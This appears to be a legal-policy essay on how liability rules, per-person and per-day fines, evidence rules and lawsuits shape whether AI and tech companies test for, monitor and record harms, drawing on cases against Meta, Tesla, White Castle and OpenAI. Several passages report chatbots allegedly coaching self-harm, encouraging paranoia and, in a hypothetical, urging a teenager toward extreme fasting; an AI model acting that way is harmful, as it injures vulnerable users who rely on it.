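Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that the people best able to foresee harm from AI have the least incentive to do so. Negligence generally covers only foreseeable harm, and ordinary people are bad at predicting AI systems because the systems' mistakes don't resemble human ones. Rane's example is a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian because its software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The victim had no way to anticipate this. Uber could have found the flaw by testing, but Rane says developers compete to release products quickly and gain little by finding or publishing flaws in their systems.

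Rane proposes that courts presume AI systems behave unpredictably and require developers to produce evidence to the contrary, such as published test results or independent evaluations. Developers with such evidence would be better protected in court, while those without it would be fully exposed to liability. This resembles Arlen and Kraakman's proposed composite regime, except that the reward for testing comes through the burden of proof instead of a smaller fine.

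Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, suggests that existing law already addresses much of this problem. The negligence standard is objective, so a developer cannot excuse itself by saying it didn't know about a commonly used technique. A plaintiff only has to show that the general nature of the harm was foreseeable, as it is when a car hits a pedestrian. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, also think a developer could plausibly be liable for releasing a powerful system without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it. AI companies' public warnings about misuse would make it harder for them to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

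Choi and van der Merwe et al. have the better legal argument, since a company gains no defense by skipping an obvious test. Rane's point about incentives is stronger for unfamiliar harms. Choi doesn't think a reasonable developer has to adopt cutting-edge research, so a company takes little legal risk by not testing for something nobody else has thought to test for.

The other difficulty is proving what a test would have found. The family of a harmed user may have to pay experts to show this, perhaps for a model that the company has since retired. If the company has a bad test result on file, that result provides much of the proof. In the earlier model, negligence law raises p₀, the chance that a company pays when it didn't look, but p₁, the chance that it pays when it did, may still be higher.

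Rane mentions a lawsuit over a fatal Tesla Autopilot crash in which the company long maintained that it did not have the relevant data, until the plaintiffs hired a forensic expert who recovered it. This was possible only because the car had recorded the data. The jury set damages at $329 million. Plaintiffs can justify paying an expert for a claim that large, but usually not for a claim of $1,000 in statutory damages.

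The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all publish safety test results for their main models, contrary to Rane's claim that they reveal no testing of how their systems could go wrong. Something other than the legal presumptions Rane proposes has persuaded them to publish these results. Kierans and colleagues suggest one possible reason, that good records help a careful developer show it took reasonable care. They cite research in which judges, attorneys and insurers agreed that this kind of documentation can lower a nuclear operator's liability. But such records mainly help companies that act on what they find.

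### What directors must arrange to hear

Shareholders can also hold a company's directors responsible for failing to keep themselves informed. In the *Caremark* decision (1996), a court in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, said directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports to them on legal compliance. Plaintiffs rarely won such cases because they had to show bad faith, not just poor judgment.

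*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened the duty. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in which three people died. According to the shareholders' complaint, managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because food safety was critical to a company that made only ice cream.

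By the same reasoning, directors of a company that makes only companion chatbots should probably arrange to receive reports on users' safety. But a quarterly report on crisis referrals might satisfy the duty even if nobody had estimated how often the chatbot made a crisis worse. Any damages normally go to the company, not to the people it injured.

### Destroying a log and never creating one

American courts treat a lost record very differently from one that was never made. A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve the relevant records, including chat logs. If it loses electronic data because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the data can't be replaced, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge order measures to repair the harm to the other side's case. If the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can tell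 the jury to presume that the data was unfavorable to the company, or enter judgment against it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison under a law Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal.

A company that routinely erases every conversation after 30 days can generally do so lawfully until it has reason to expect a claim. If a family's lawyer writes 20 days after a conversation, the company has to save it. If the letter comes after 40 days, the conversation is already gone and the company has probably done nothing wrong. A company that never stored conversations, or never counted how many involved self-harm, has no such record to preserve. Sanctions for destroying evidence make it risky to delete damaging records, and may also make some companies more reluctant to create them.

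### The European approach

European law will soon make missing evidence more costly for firms. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. It imposes strict liability for defective products and counts software as a product. Victims can claim for physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm.

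Under Article 9 of the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can have the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the company does not, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to prove otherwise. If the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove her case, she may need to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. A company without logs could then find it hard to rebut the presumption.

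The directive's recitals, which explain how to read it, go further than American practice. According to the text printed by the Council of the European Union, the evidence a company must disclose includes new documents compiled from what it already has. A developer that stored its transcripts but never counted the harmful ones might therefore have to produce the count for a court. If it never stored the transcripts, it would have nothing to compile. The recitals address that case only where another law required the product to keep logs. A product without the required logging counts as defective unless the company proves otherwise. The AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but most companion chatbots fall outside that category.

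The outcome is less clear if a company destroyed a log before anyone asked for it, because Article 9 covers only evidence at the company's disposal. Under the directive, national law determines any other penalties for failing to disclose evidence.

Article 11 allows one defense based on ignorance. A company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Under the recitals, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company itself knew. The test also covers the time the product remains under the company's control, so a developer that keeps running and updating a chatbot probably has to keep up with new research.

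Under the directive, a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The European Union also excludes information from the definition of a product, so a developer could argue that harmful advice is information rather than a fault in its software. A separate proposal on AI liability might have filled some gaps, but the European Commission abandoned it in 2025. Members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving it (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

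### One untested harm under four rules

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot starts to encourage extreme fasting after weeks of conversation about dieting. Its developer tested only short conversations. A sixteen-year-old girl follows the advice and ends up in the hospital with anorexia. The table compares a company where nobody thought of testing long conversations with one where a manager canceled the test because she expected a bad result. In both versions, we assume that the girl's family can prove the chatbot caused her illness and that each rule in the table covers this kind of harm.

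| Rule | Nobody thought of the test | A manager canceled the test |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, as in the EU directive | Pays, unless nobody could have discovered the defect | The same |
| Negligence | Pays if a reasonable developer would have run the test | Very likely pays |
| Actual knowledge | Pays nothing | Pays if the court finds willful blindness |
| Higher fine for intent, as in SB 1119 | Up to $5,000 if negligent | Possibly up to $15,000 |

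The European defense would probably fail in both cases, because current methods can easily simulate a few weeks of conversation. Under negligence, the family of the girl whose chatbot nobody tested would need an expert to say that other developers ran such tests, or should have. The canceled plan would make the other family's case much easier, since it shows that the test was practical and that someone foresaw the danger. Under the actual-knowledge rule, that family would still have to prove that the manager thought the harm highly probable, and an email saying only that the test "might cause problems" would leave that open to dispute.

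## What changes when fines are counted per person or per day?

Once a court has found a violation, the fine often depends on a count that someone has to supply. In 2023, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, accusing it of concealing what it knew about sexual exploitation and compulsive use. The state's Unfair Practices Act allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each willful violation, so in March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe had to decide how many teenagers Meta had misled about the safety of its platforms.

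### Counting teenagers in New Mexico

According to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge told the jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because nobody had properly informed them of the alleged risks, or who would not have used it if they had known. The jurors were to count people, not visits or posts, whether or not those people came to harm. A girl who enjoyed Instagram for years would count if a proper warning would have kept her away.

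The state asked the jury to count every teenage user. Lee (2026), in *One in three teens ‘experienced problematic use’ of Meta platforms*, reports that its lawyer, Linda Singer, started from an estimated 208,700 monthly users under 18. She multiplied by the maximum penalty and by two, because the state alleged both deceptive and unconscionable practices:

208,700 × $5,000 × 2 = $2.087 billion.

The jury found 37,500 violations on each count, according to Dinzeo, Hughes and Swift (2026), in *Meta faces $375m penalty as jury finds liability in N.M. social media*, and chose the maximum for all of them:

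37,500 × $5,000 × 2 = $375 million.

One juror, Linda Payton, said the jury had compromised on the number of teenagers but not on the amount, because she thought each child was worth the maximum (Newsday, 2026). The jurors therefore negotiated the number of teenagers, which cut the state's request by more than four-fifths.

Figures for the count came from Meta's own records. An expert witness testified that, according to Meta's internal data, Instagram averaged 180,116 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico between 2018 and 2024. The Albuquerque Journal's *Jurors begin deliberations in state's trial against Meta* gives the state's total for Facebook and Instagram as 221,000, not 208,700, and reports that the state said it came from Meta. Meta's lawyer objected that New Mexico has only about 143,000 teenagers. The state replied that the excess probably consisted of children under 13 who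 had lied about their age. That explanation did not help Meta, because its rules ban children under 13.

A company that sells advertising would find it hard to stop counting its users. New Mexico could therefore base its request for $2 billion in fines on the number of users, without any study of how many teenagers the platforms had hurt.

### How a prevalence estimate could change the count

The state used Meta's research on harm mainly to show what the company knew. Singer told the jury that Meta's internal research had found problematic use among one in three teenagers and that Meta had not disclosed this finding. This helped the state argue that the violations were willful, a requirement for any penalty.

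Singer also offered the jury a smaller alternative of $1.3 billion, which Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (2026) describes as based on the state's estimate that 21% of teenage users experienced harm. The article does not link the 21% to a Meta survey. The total is also hard to reconcile with that estimate, since 21% of 208,700 teenagers is about 43,800, which would give $438 million on two counts. The trial is therefore not a confirmed case of a company's own prevalence estimate being used to multiply a fine, although the state was clearly willing to use a prevalence figure that way.

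Meta had figures that could have been used to calculate the fine. A 2022 internal presentation reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviors associated with problematic use. Applying that rate to the state's 208,700 users on both counts would produce a fine of $382 million, close to the verdict, though nothing suggests that the jurors calculated it this way. The one-in-three figure would produce about $696 million. Both amounts are much less than the state's main request.

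A prevalence estimate can reduce a fine if the court would otherwise count every user. The basic model of expected liability assumed that a company pays only for users it harmed, but a state with no measure of harm may seek a fine for every user. In an invented example, a company's chatbot has 200,000 teenage users, and the company faces a fine of $5,000 for each one counted. Without a study, the state has a 10% chance of winning, and the court counts all of them if it does, so the expected fine is $100 million. A study raises the state's chance to 30%, but the court then counts only the share of users the study found to be affected.

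- If the study found 5%, the expected fine is $15 million.
- If it found 50%, the expected fine is $150 million.
- The company is better off with the study if the share is below one-third.

Per-person penalties could encourage a company to measure harms it expects to be rare and avoid measuring those it fears are common, leaving the least data on the worst problems.

The court would also have to trust the company's number. Meta publishes figures on the prevalence of content that breaks its rules, but an expert testified that they reflect Meta's ability to detect problems, not how common those problems are. The judge found that these reports did not adequately disclose the risks to young users. Under an instruction like New Mexico's, even an excellent estimate of harm would measure something slightly different from what the jury must decide.

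### Counting an entire state

In September 2026 another Santa Fe jury counted far more violations, in a case about Facebook's statements on privacy and content moderation. The lawsuit followed the discovery that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had harvested data from millions of Facebook users. Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, report that jurors found 26 of 29 statements misleading and multiplied that number by the statements' potential audience in the state, for a total of more than 43 million violations.

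New Mexico had about 1.4 million active Facebook users, but on certain counts the jury found 2.1 million violations, a number equal to the state's entire population, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). The state could therefore rely on a census figure instead of estimating how many people had read the statements. Meta argues that people who didn't use Facebook should not count, and that the state never proved that any New Mexican saw the statements or was harmed by them.

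Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, considers the lack of proof of who saw what the most vulnerable point of the judgment against Meta on appeal. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, sees a good deal of double counting, because one person could be counted once for each misleading statement. If the appeal courts require proof of who saw what, Meta's viewing logs will matter much more in calculating the multiplier. A ruling in Meta's favor could therefore lower fines but give companies a new reason to keep shorter logs.

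Internal warnings also influenced the amount. The judge, Francis Mathew, found that Facebook kept making promises after its own employees had warned that it could not keep them (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). In the model's terms, a record of such warnings can raise both the fine per violation and the chance of having to pay it.

No published evidence yet shows that either verdict has changed what Meta or other companies measure. Meta has said it will appeal both. Its shares rose after each decision, although $25 billion is about 1.7% of the roughly $1.5 trillion Meta was worth in March.

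### Counting fingerprints in Illinois

Illinois first counted violations by event, then by person. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints, face scans and similar data. People can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one.

Latrina Cothron managed a restaurant for White Castle, a hamburger chain whose employees scanned their fingerprints to see their pay stubs and use its computers. She sued because the company had collected these scans for years without the required consent. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 current and former employees, or about $1.8 million each. At $1,000 per scan, that is 1,800 scans, which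 an employee who scanned twice a shift would reach in less than four years.

The majority pointed out that judges could award less and suggested that the legislature reconsider the law. The dissenters objected that employees would now gain by waiting to sue while the scans accumulated. In August 2024 Illinois amended the act so that repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation. Damages for collecting the fingerprints of White Castle's 9,500 employees would then total $9.5 million at the negligence rate.

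When each scan counts as a separate violation, the scanner's log is needed to calculate what a company owes. After the amendment, a list of employees is enough. The chatbot laws that set penalties per "violation" without defining the term leave courts with a similar choice between counting conversations and counting users. If courts count conversations, a developer that stores all of them will have a complete record of the violations it can be charged for. If they count users, the developer gains less by deleting later conversations with a user once it has kept the first, but it also owes nothing more for failing the same user again.

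Some companies have kept features or products out of Illinois. In 2018 Google left the state out of an app feature that matched selfies to faces in paintings. Sony does not sell Aibo, a robot dog that recognizes its owners' faces, in Illinois. In November 2021, about eight months after a judge approved a $650 million settlement under the Illinois act, Facebook announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete more than a billion people's face templates. Facebook cited broader public concerns and unclear regulation, so the settlement was probably only part of the reason.

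These decisions came before the *Cothron* ruling, so they can't show what per-scan counting did. Google also left out Texas, whose biometric law gives individuals no right to sue. To isolate the effect of the counting unit, someone would need to compare what companies recorded before *Cothron*, between the ruling and the 2024 amendment, and after the amendment, but that evidence is missing.

The comparison with AI monitoring is also imperfect because the Illinois law penalizes the unauthorized recording itself. A company can comply by no longer scanning faces, whereas a chatbot developer that stops flagging suicidal users may be breaking the law. A closer parallel is a dataset of about a million photographs of faces that IBM released in 2019 to help researchers reduce bias in face recognition. Illinois residents pictured in it sued IBM under the act, and later Microsoft and Amazon, which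 had downloaded it. A federal judge ruled for Microsoft and Amazon in 2022, but only because the relevant conduct hadn't occurred in Illinois. A per-person penalty for collecting data can therefore threaten a company that collects it to look for harm.

### Counting days

Suppose an update breaks a companion chatbot's crisis protocol, and the developer faces New York's maximum penalty of $15,000 a day. If the developer doesn't monitor the protocol, the fault lasts 400 days, until the model is replaced, and the chance of a sanction is 5%. If the developer monitors it, it finds and fixes the fault by day 40, but its records raise the chance of a sanction to 30%.

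The result depends on whether days are counted from the violation or only from when the company learns of it. The table assumes that repairs take 40 days in the second case, and it leaves out the cost of monitoring.

| Rule | What the company does | Days counted | Maximum fine | Chance of sanction | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts at the violation | Never looks | 400 | $6 million | 5% | $300,000 |
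| Clock starts at the violation | Looks | 40 | $600,000 | 30% | $180,000 |
| Clock starts at knowledge | Never looks | 0 | $0 | 5% | $0 |
| Clock starts at knowledge | Looks | 40 | $600,000 | 30% | $180,000 |
| Clock starts at the violation, $3 million cap | Never looks | 400 | $3 million | 5% | $150,000 |
| Clock starts at the violation, $3 million cap | Looks | 40 | $600,000 | 30% | $180,000 |

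When daily fines accrue from the start of the violation, monitoring saves $120,000. It makes the violation ten times shorter, so it saves money as long as the chance of a sanction stays below 50%, ten times the chance without monitoring. As in the basic model, the size of the daily fine doesn't affect which choice is cheaper.

If daily fines start only when a company learns of a fault, a company that never finds out pays nothing. Repairing faults faster makes looking for them less expensive, but not free, since even a ten-day repair has an expected cost of $45,000. Courts can restore the incentive to look by applying constructive knowledge, which treats a company as knowing what it should have known. If a court decides that a reasonable company would have noticed the fault by day 60, a company that never looked faces 340 days of fines and an expected cost of $255,000, which makes looking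 cheaper again.

New York's AI companion law has no stated requirement that a company know about a violation, so daily fines presumably start when the violation does. New York City's law on automated hiring tools likewise counts each day that an employer uses a tool without the required audit. Reporting deadlines more often run from discovery, since a company can't report an incident it doesn't know about.

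Even a clock that starts at the violation mainly rewards companies that look early. If the company runs its first check on day 300 and finishes the repair on day 340, it has already accumulated most of the possible fine. Its expected cost is then $1.53 million, compared with $300,000 if it had left the fault alone. To come out ahead, it would have to fix the fault by day 66. A developer that has neglected its monitoring for a year may therefore have more reason to continue neglecting it than a developer that has just launched a product. (A long failure also gives outsiders more time to notice, which would raise the 5%.)

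Counting the people affected is safer for a developer when fines are daily, although a court that sees a high number might set a fine closer to the maximum. The riskier records are those that show when the fault was present, such as release notes and test results from each version of the model. Engineers need these to repair the product, so a developer would have trouble doing without them.

A daily fine gives a developer little reason to repair the product for most users first. Suppose the developer could restore the crisis protocol for 95% of users on day 10 and for the rest on day 40. A court that treated the remaining 5% as a continuing violation could still count 40 days. Under a per-person penalty, the early repair would save the developer a lot of money.

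These are predictions based on arithmetic. No published data appear to compare how developers monitor their products under per-day and per-person penalties, and New York's law has been in force only since November 2025.

### Caps and cure periods

A cap can remove the incentive to monitor, because it usually lowers the fine for a long violation but not for a short one. In the example, a $3 million cap halves the expected cost of never monitoring to $150,000, while the cost of monitoring stays at $180,000. Monitoring remains cheaper only if the cap exceeds $3.6 million. A cap on a per-person penalty has the same effect once enough users are harmed to reach it.

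Legislators have good reason to cap fines, since an uncapped count can ruin a company or produce a sum like White Castle's $17 billion. But a single cap gives the largest discount to the companies that let violations go on longest. Legislators could preserve the incentive to look for violations by setting a lower cap for companies that find their own.

A cure period lets a company avoid a fine by fixing the violation within a set time. Under Texas's TRAIGA, the attorney general must notify a company before suing and then wait 60 days. If the company fixes the violation in that time and confirms this in writing, the attorney general cannot sue.

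A company that can repair its product within 60 days therefore risks little by waiting for the attorney general's letter. Looking for violations earlier would save it money only if the repair takes longer than that. With a 90-day repair, for example, a court might fine it for the 30 days after the cure period, up to $1.2 million at the maximum of $40,000 a day. Texas gives companies a stronger reason to look for violations they cannot cure, since waiting for the letter would not spare them the fine. The law took effect only in January 2026, so there is no good evidence yet on whether developers in Texas wait for notices.

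European regulators generally use daily penalties to end violations they have already identified. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, the European Commission can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it fails to comply with certain decisions. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, that is up to about €1.4 million a day. In October 2025, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, fined the online forum 4chan £20,000 for not answering an information request and added £100 a day for up to 60 days.

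By the time a daily penalty begins, the company has received a decision or a request and knows what it must do. The penalty gives it a reason to comply quickly, but little reason to look for problems the regulator hasn't found. Ofcom's penalty can still affect what the regulator learns, by making it more expensive for a company to withhold information it already has.

### Who decides the total

Judges and juries can change either the count or the amount per violation. In New Mexico's child safety case, the jury lowered the number of teenagers counted and kept the $5,000 per violation. In the state's privacy case, the jury adopted the very large count and left the amount to Judge Mathew. He found that the law justified nearly $219.5 billion, then ordered $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, while Meta had proposed no more than $3.45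 billion and argued that a massive fine would violate constitutional limits.

Such a total can change after a verdict, as it did in an Illinois case. In 2022 a federal jury found that BNSF, a railroad, had violated the state's biometric privacy act 45,600 times by scanning truck drivers' fingerprints without consent. The judge entered a judgment of $228 million, or $5,000 per violation. He later threw out the award and said a jury should decide the amount, because the act allows damages but doesn't require them. BNSF then settled for $75 million.

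If a judge picks a total that seems reasonable and then sets the per-person amount to fit it, one more affected user adds almost nothing to the fine, and an accurate count carries less risk than it would appear from the statute. If the court applies the maximum for each person, as the New Mexico jury did, each additional user adds the full $5,000. A developer won't learn which method a court will use until years after it has to decide whether to count harmed users.

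## What changes when injured users can sue?

Both New Mexico verdicts came from suits by the state's attorney general, who could have settled for a smaller sum or not sued at all. An injured user can sue without a regulator's permission, and once her case is under way, she can use discovery to make the company hand over its records.

A court can order a developer to hand over chat logs within days of a lawsuit. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, saying that her ex-boyfriend would use the chatbot to plan violence. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI until April 17, about a week after she sued, to give her lawyers the man's chat logs. The chats were in his account, so she had no other obvious way to read them.

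### The flags in the Raine case

Adam Raine's parents, who are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, started with more evidence because they found his conversations on his devices after he died. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages in those conversations for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Weekly flags allegedly rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April 2025, when he died. The last photograph he uploaded allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk.

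OpenAI lets outside developers use its moderation tool, so anyone who has a transcript can produce scores like these. The family's lawyers may therefore not have needed OpenAI's internal files, and deleting the flags would have done little to protect the company. If the figures are right, they show that software could detect the danger, but not that an employee knew about it, which would matter more for punitive damages. OpenAI could cite the 0% score to argue that its system gave no warning at the end, and the family could cite it to argue that the system was defective.

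OpenAI's defense relies on the same conversations. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it. Without a transcript, OpenAI would lose this defense, but it probably wouldn't have been sued either, since the family's lawyers write that ChatGPT's role would have stayed hidden if his parents hadn't searched his devices. But users want chat history, so a developer can't easily stop storing it.

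### A flag that nobody reported to the police

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then herself. Survivors and victims' families are suing OpenAI for failing to warn the police. They allege that, eight months before the shooting, OpenAI's automated system flagged her account for planning gun violence (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI admits it banned the account, and Associated Press (2026) reports that the company considered alerting the police but didn't. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it learned of only after the shooting.

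The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police, but that company leaders overruled them. In thirty complaints from September 2026, plaintiffs blame Chris Lehane, who runs public relations and policy. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says Lehane had no part in the decision and that public relations played no role. Altman has apologized to the town for not alerting the police, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

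The ban shows that OpenAI had noticed something seriously wrong with the account, but not who decided against calling the police or why. Discovery would give the plaintiffs a chance to get internal messages that might show this.

If OpenAI had never scanned for threats, the plaintiffs would have had to argue that a reasonable company would have done so, which is a much harder case to win. This is the clearest example so far of an AI developer facing more liability because it scanned for threats. But the plaintiffs mainly object to what OpenAI did after scanning, and a call to the police might have prevented both the shooting and the lawsuits. Other developers could respond by reporting more threats or by having people review fewer of them.

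The second account is different because OpenAI can say it didn't know. That may not be enough in a negligence case, since the plaintiffs could argue that a company that bans someone over a possible attack should check whether she comes back.

OpenAI wants Canadian courts to hear the cases. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports the company's argument that much of the evidence about causation is in British Columbia, where a California court can't compel people to produce it. The people likely to have this evidence include police officers, school officials and mental health providers. Their records could help OpenAI argue that others had better chances to prevent the shooting.

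### An order to keep deleted conversations

A lawsuit can also change how long a company keeps its logs. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for using their articles without permission. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete, which it normally erases within 30 days. OpenAI had to keep storing new conversations until September 2025, and Wang later ordered it to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

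The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles for ordinary users. OpenAI had accused the Times of using contrived prompts to get its examples. If copying is rare in the sample, that would support OpenAI's fair use defense, which the company has to prove. If it is common, the logs would help the publishers show how much they lost. Without logs, the publishers would have had to rely mainly on their own prompts, which would probably have suited OpenAI better.

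A developer that deletes conversations after 30 days to limit its liability therefore can't be sure it will be able to continue. A court order in one lawsuit can suspend the policy for everyone, even if the dispute has nothing to do with users' safety. Wang's order didn't apply to business customers with zero-retention agreements, whose conversations OpenAI doesn't store at all. That exemption gives a developer that fears lawsuits a reason to offer more zero-retention products, although they also leave it with no conversations to study when something goes wrong.

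Plaintiffs can also use evidence from one lawsuit in another. The Raine complaint cites the transcript of a hearing in the copyright litigation where OpenAI explained how it trains its models to refuse dangerous requests. The family uses the transcript to argue that OpenAI could have stopped their son's conversations.

### Data that Tesla said it didn't have

The fatal Tesla crash that Rane describes led to *Benavides v. Tesla*. The expert who recovered the missing data from the car's computer also found that the car had sent a copy to Tesla soon after the crash. The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the car had detected the parked vehicle it hit. Tesla denied hiding anything.

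Other evidence helped Tesla by showing that the driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla one-third responsible. Tesla's share of the $329 million in damages, including punitive damages, was about $243 million.

If the car had never recorded the data, the plaintiffs would have had a weaker case about what it detected. But Tesla probably hurt itself by denying it had the data instead of producing it at the start, because the dispute let the plaintiffs tell the jury that Tesla had concealed evidence. A chatbot developer could make the same mistake if its lawyers tell a court that no flags exist and an engineer later finds them in a backup.

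### Who belongs to the class?

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of many others with similar claims. Federal courts disagree about whether the plaintiffs need a reliable way to identify those others. In *Carrera v. Bayer* (2013), the appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states overturned the approval of a class of people who had bought a diet supplement in drugstores. Bayer had no list of buyers, and the court doubted that the buyers' own word was enough to identify them. The appeals court for California and other western states rejected that requirement in *Briseno v. ConAgra* (2017), a case about cooking oil.

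A chatbot developer usually has a list of its account holders, but it may not have a list of the users it failed. Suppose lawyers want to sue under California's SB 243 on behalf of every user who wrote about suicide and got no referral. If the company stored its classifier's flags, the lawyers can compare them with its record of referrals. If it stored only the transcripts, an expert could clearly still run a classifier over them, at a higher cost. If it stored neither, the lawyers would have to find the users one at a time.

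Detailed records can also reduce the number of people who can recover damages in a class action. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The parties agreed that the bureau had sent reports on only 1,853 of them to other businesses during the period at issue. The Supreme Court ruled that the other 6,332 could not recover damages in federal court for the false label. A developer that can show which users its chatbot harmed could limit its liability in the same way.

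These class actions are more likely over data or missing safeguards than over injuries, because the cause of a suicide or a delusion differs from one person to the next. California instead coordinates injury suits before one judge. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) describes an order that combined 13 suits, including Raine, partly to manage their shared discovery. Each family still has to prove its own case, but an internal study that OpenAI hands over once could help many of them.

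### Lawyers' fees and small claims

In most American lawsuits each side pays its own lawyers, so few people would sue over $1,000. SB 243 also lets users who win recover reasonable attorneys' fees (Perkins Coie, *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*, 2026). A lawyer can then take a small claim without charging the client and collect from the company if the client wins.

Suppose a case costs a lawyer $30,000 in time and expenses, and a court would award $50,000 in fees for a win. The lawyer needs at least a 60% chance of winning to break even. A user whose transcript shows three messages about suicide and no referral might have an 80% chance, while a user who can't get her transcript because she lost access to her account might have a 25% chance. The lawyer would take only the first case.

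Fee awards therefore encourage suits mainly where good records exist, but users can keep those records themselves. When a user can prove the violation from her phone, a developer gains little by not looking for it. In the earlier example, monitoring became the cheaper choice once a company that never looked had more than an 18% chance of paying. Fee awards could raise the chance above 18% if many users kept their transcripts and realized they had a claim. They would help much less with slow harms that users don't connect with the chatbot.

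### A regulator's promise

Arlen and Kraakman's remedy is to reduce penalties for companies that look for violations and report them. A prosecutor can promise lower public fines, but she can't promise that injured users won't sue.

In the earlier example, a company expected to pay $50,000 in fines if it didn't monitor and $180,000 if it did. Suppose each harmed user can also win $1,000 in a private suit, with the same chance of success as the government. The company now expects to pay $100,000 in fines and damages if it doesn't monitor. If it does monitor, it still expects to pay its users $180,000, even if the prosecutor waives the whole fine. Even when monitoring itself is free, waiving the fine makes monitoring the cheaper choice only if the private claims average less than about $385.

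Reporting to the government can also give private plaintiffs new evidence. A company that investigates an incident through its lawyers might share the results with a prosecutor in return for a lower fine. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a company that voluntarily gives privileged documents to the government can't withhold them from private plaintiffs, even if the government agreed to keep them confidential. Most other federal appeals courts agree.

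Texas avoids part of this problem because only its attorney general can enforce TRAIGA, although injured people there can still sue for negligence. Legislators can also extend leniency to some private claims. Under a 2004 federal law, a price-fixing cartel member that confesses and helps the victims owes them their actual losses instead of three times as much.

### Two kinds of plaintiff in October 2026

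Public and private plaintiffs both sued OpenAI in mid-October 2026. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own state courts under consumer protection laws. They allege that OpenAI claimed ChatGPT was safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI says it has already built protections for children and wants policies that cover the whole industry.

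The private cases were fewer and narrower. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists four suits by individuals who say OpenAI's products harmed them, and one proposed class action over children's data on behalf of a mother and her two children. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that helped file those four suits, expects them to join the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco.

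Two other governments had already sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June, and British Columbia sued in September over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

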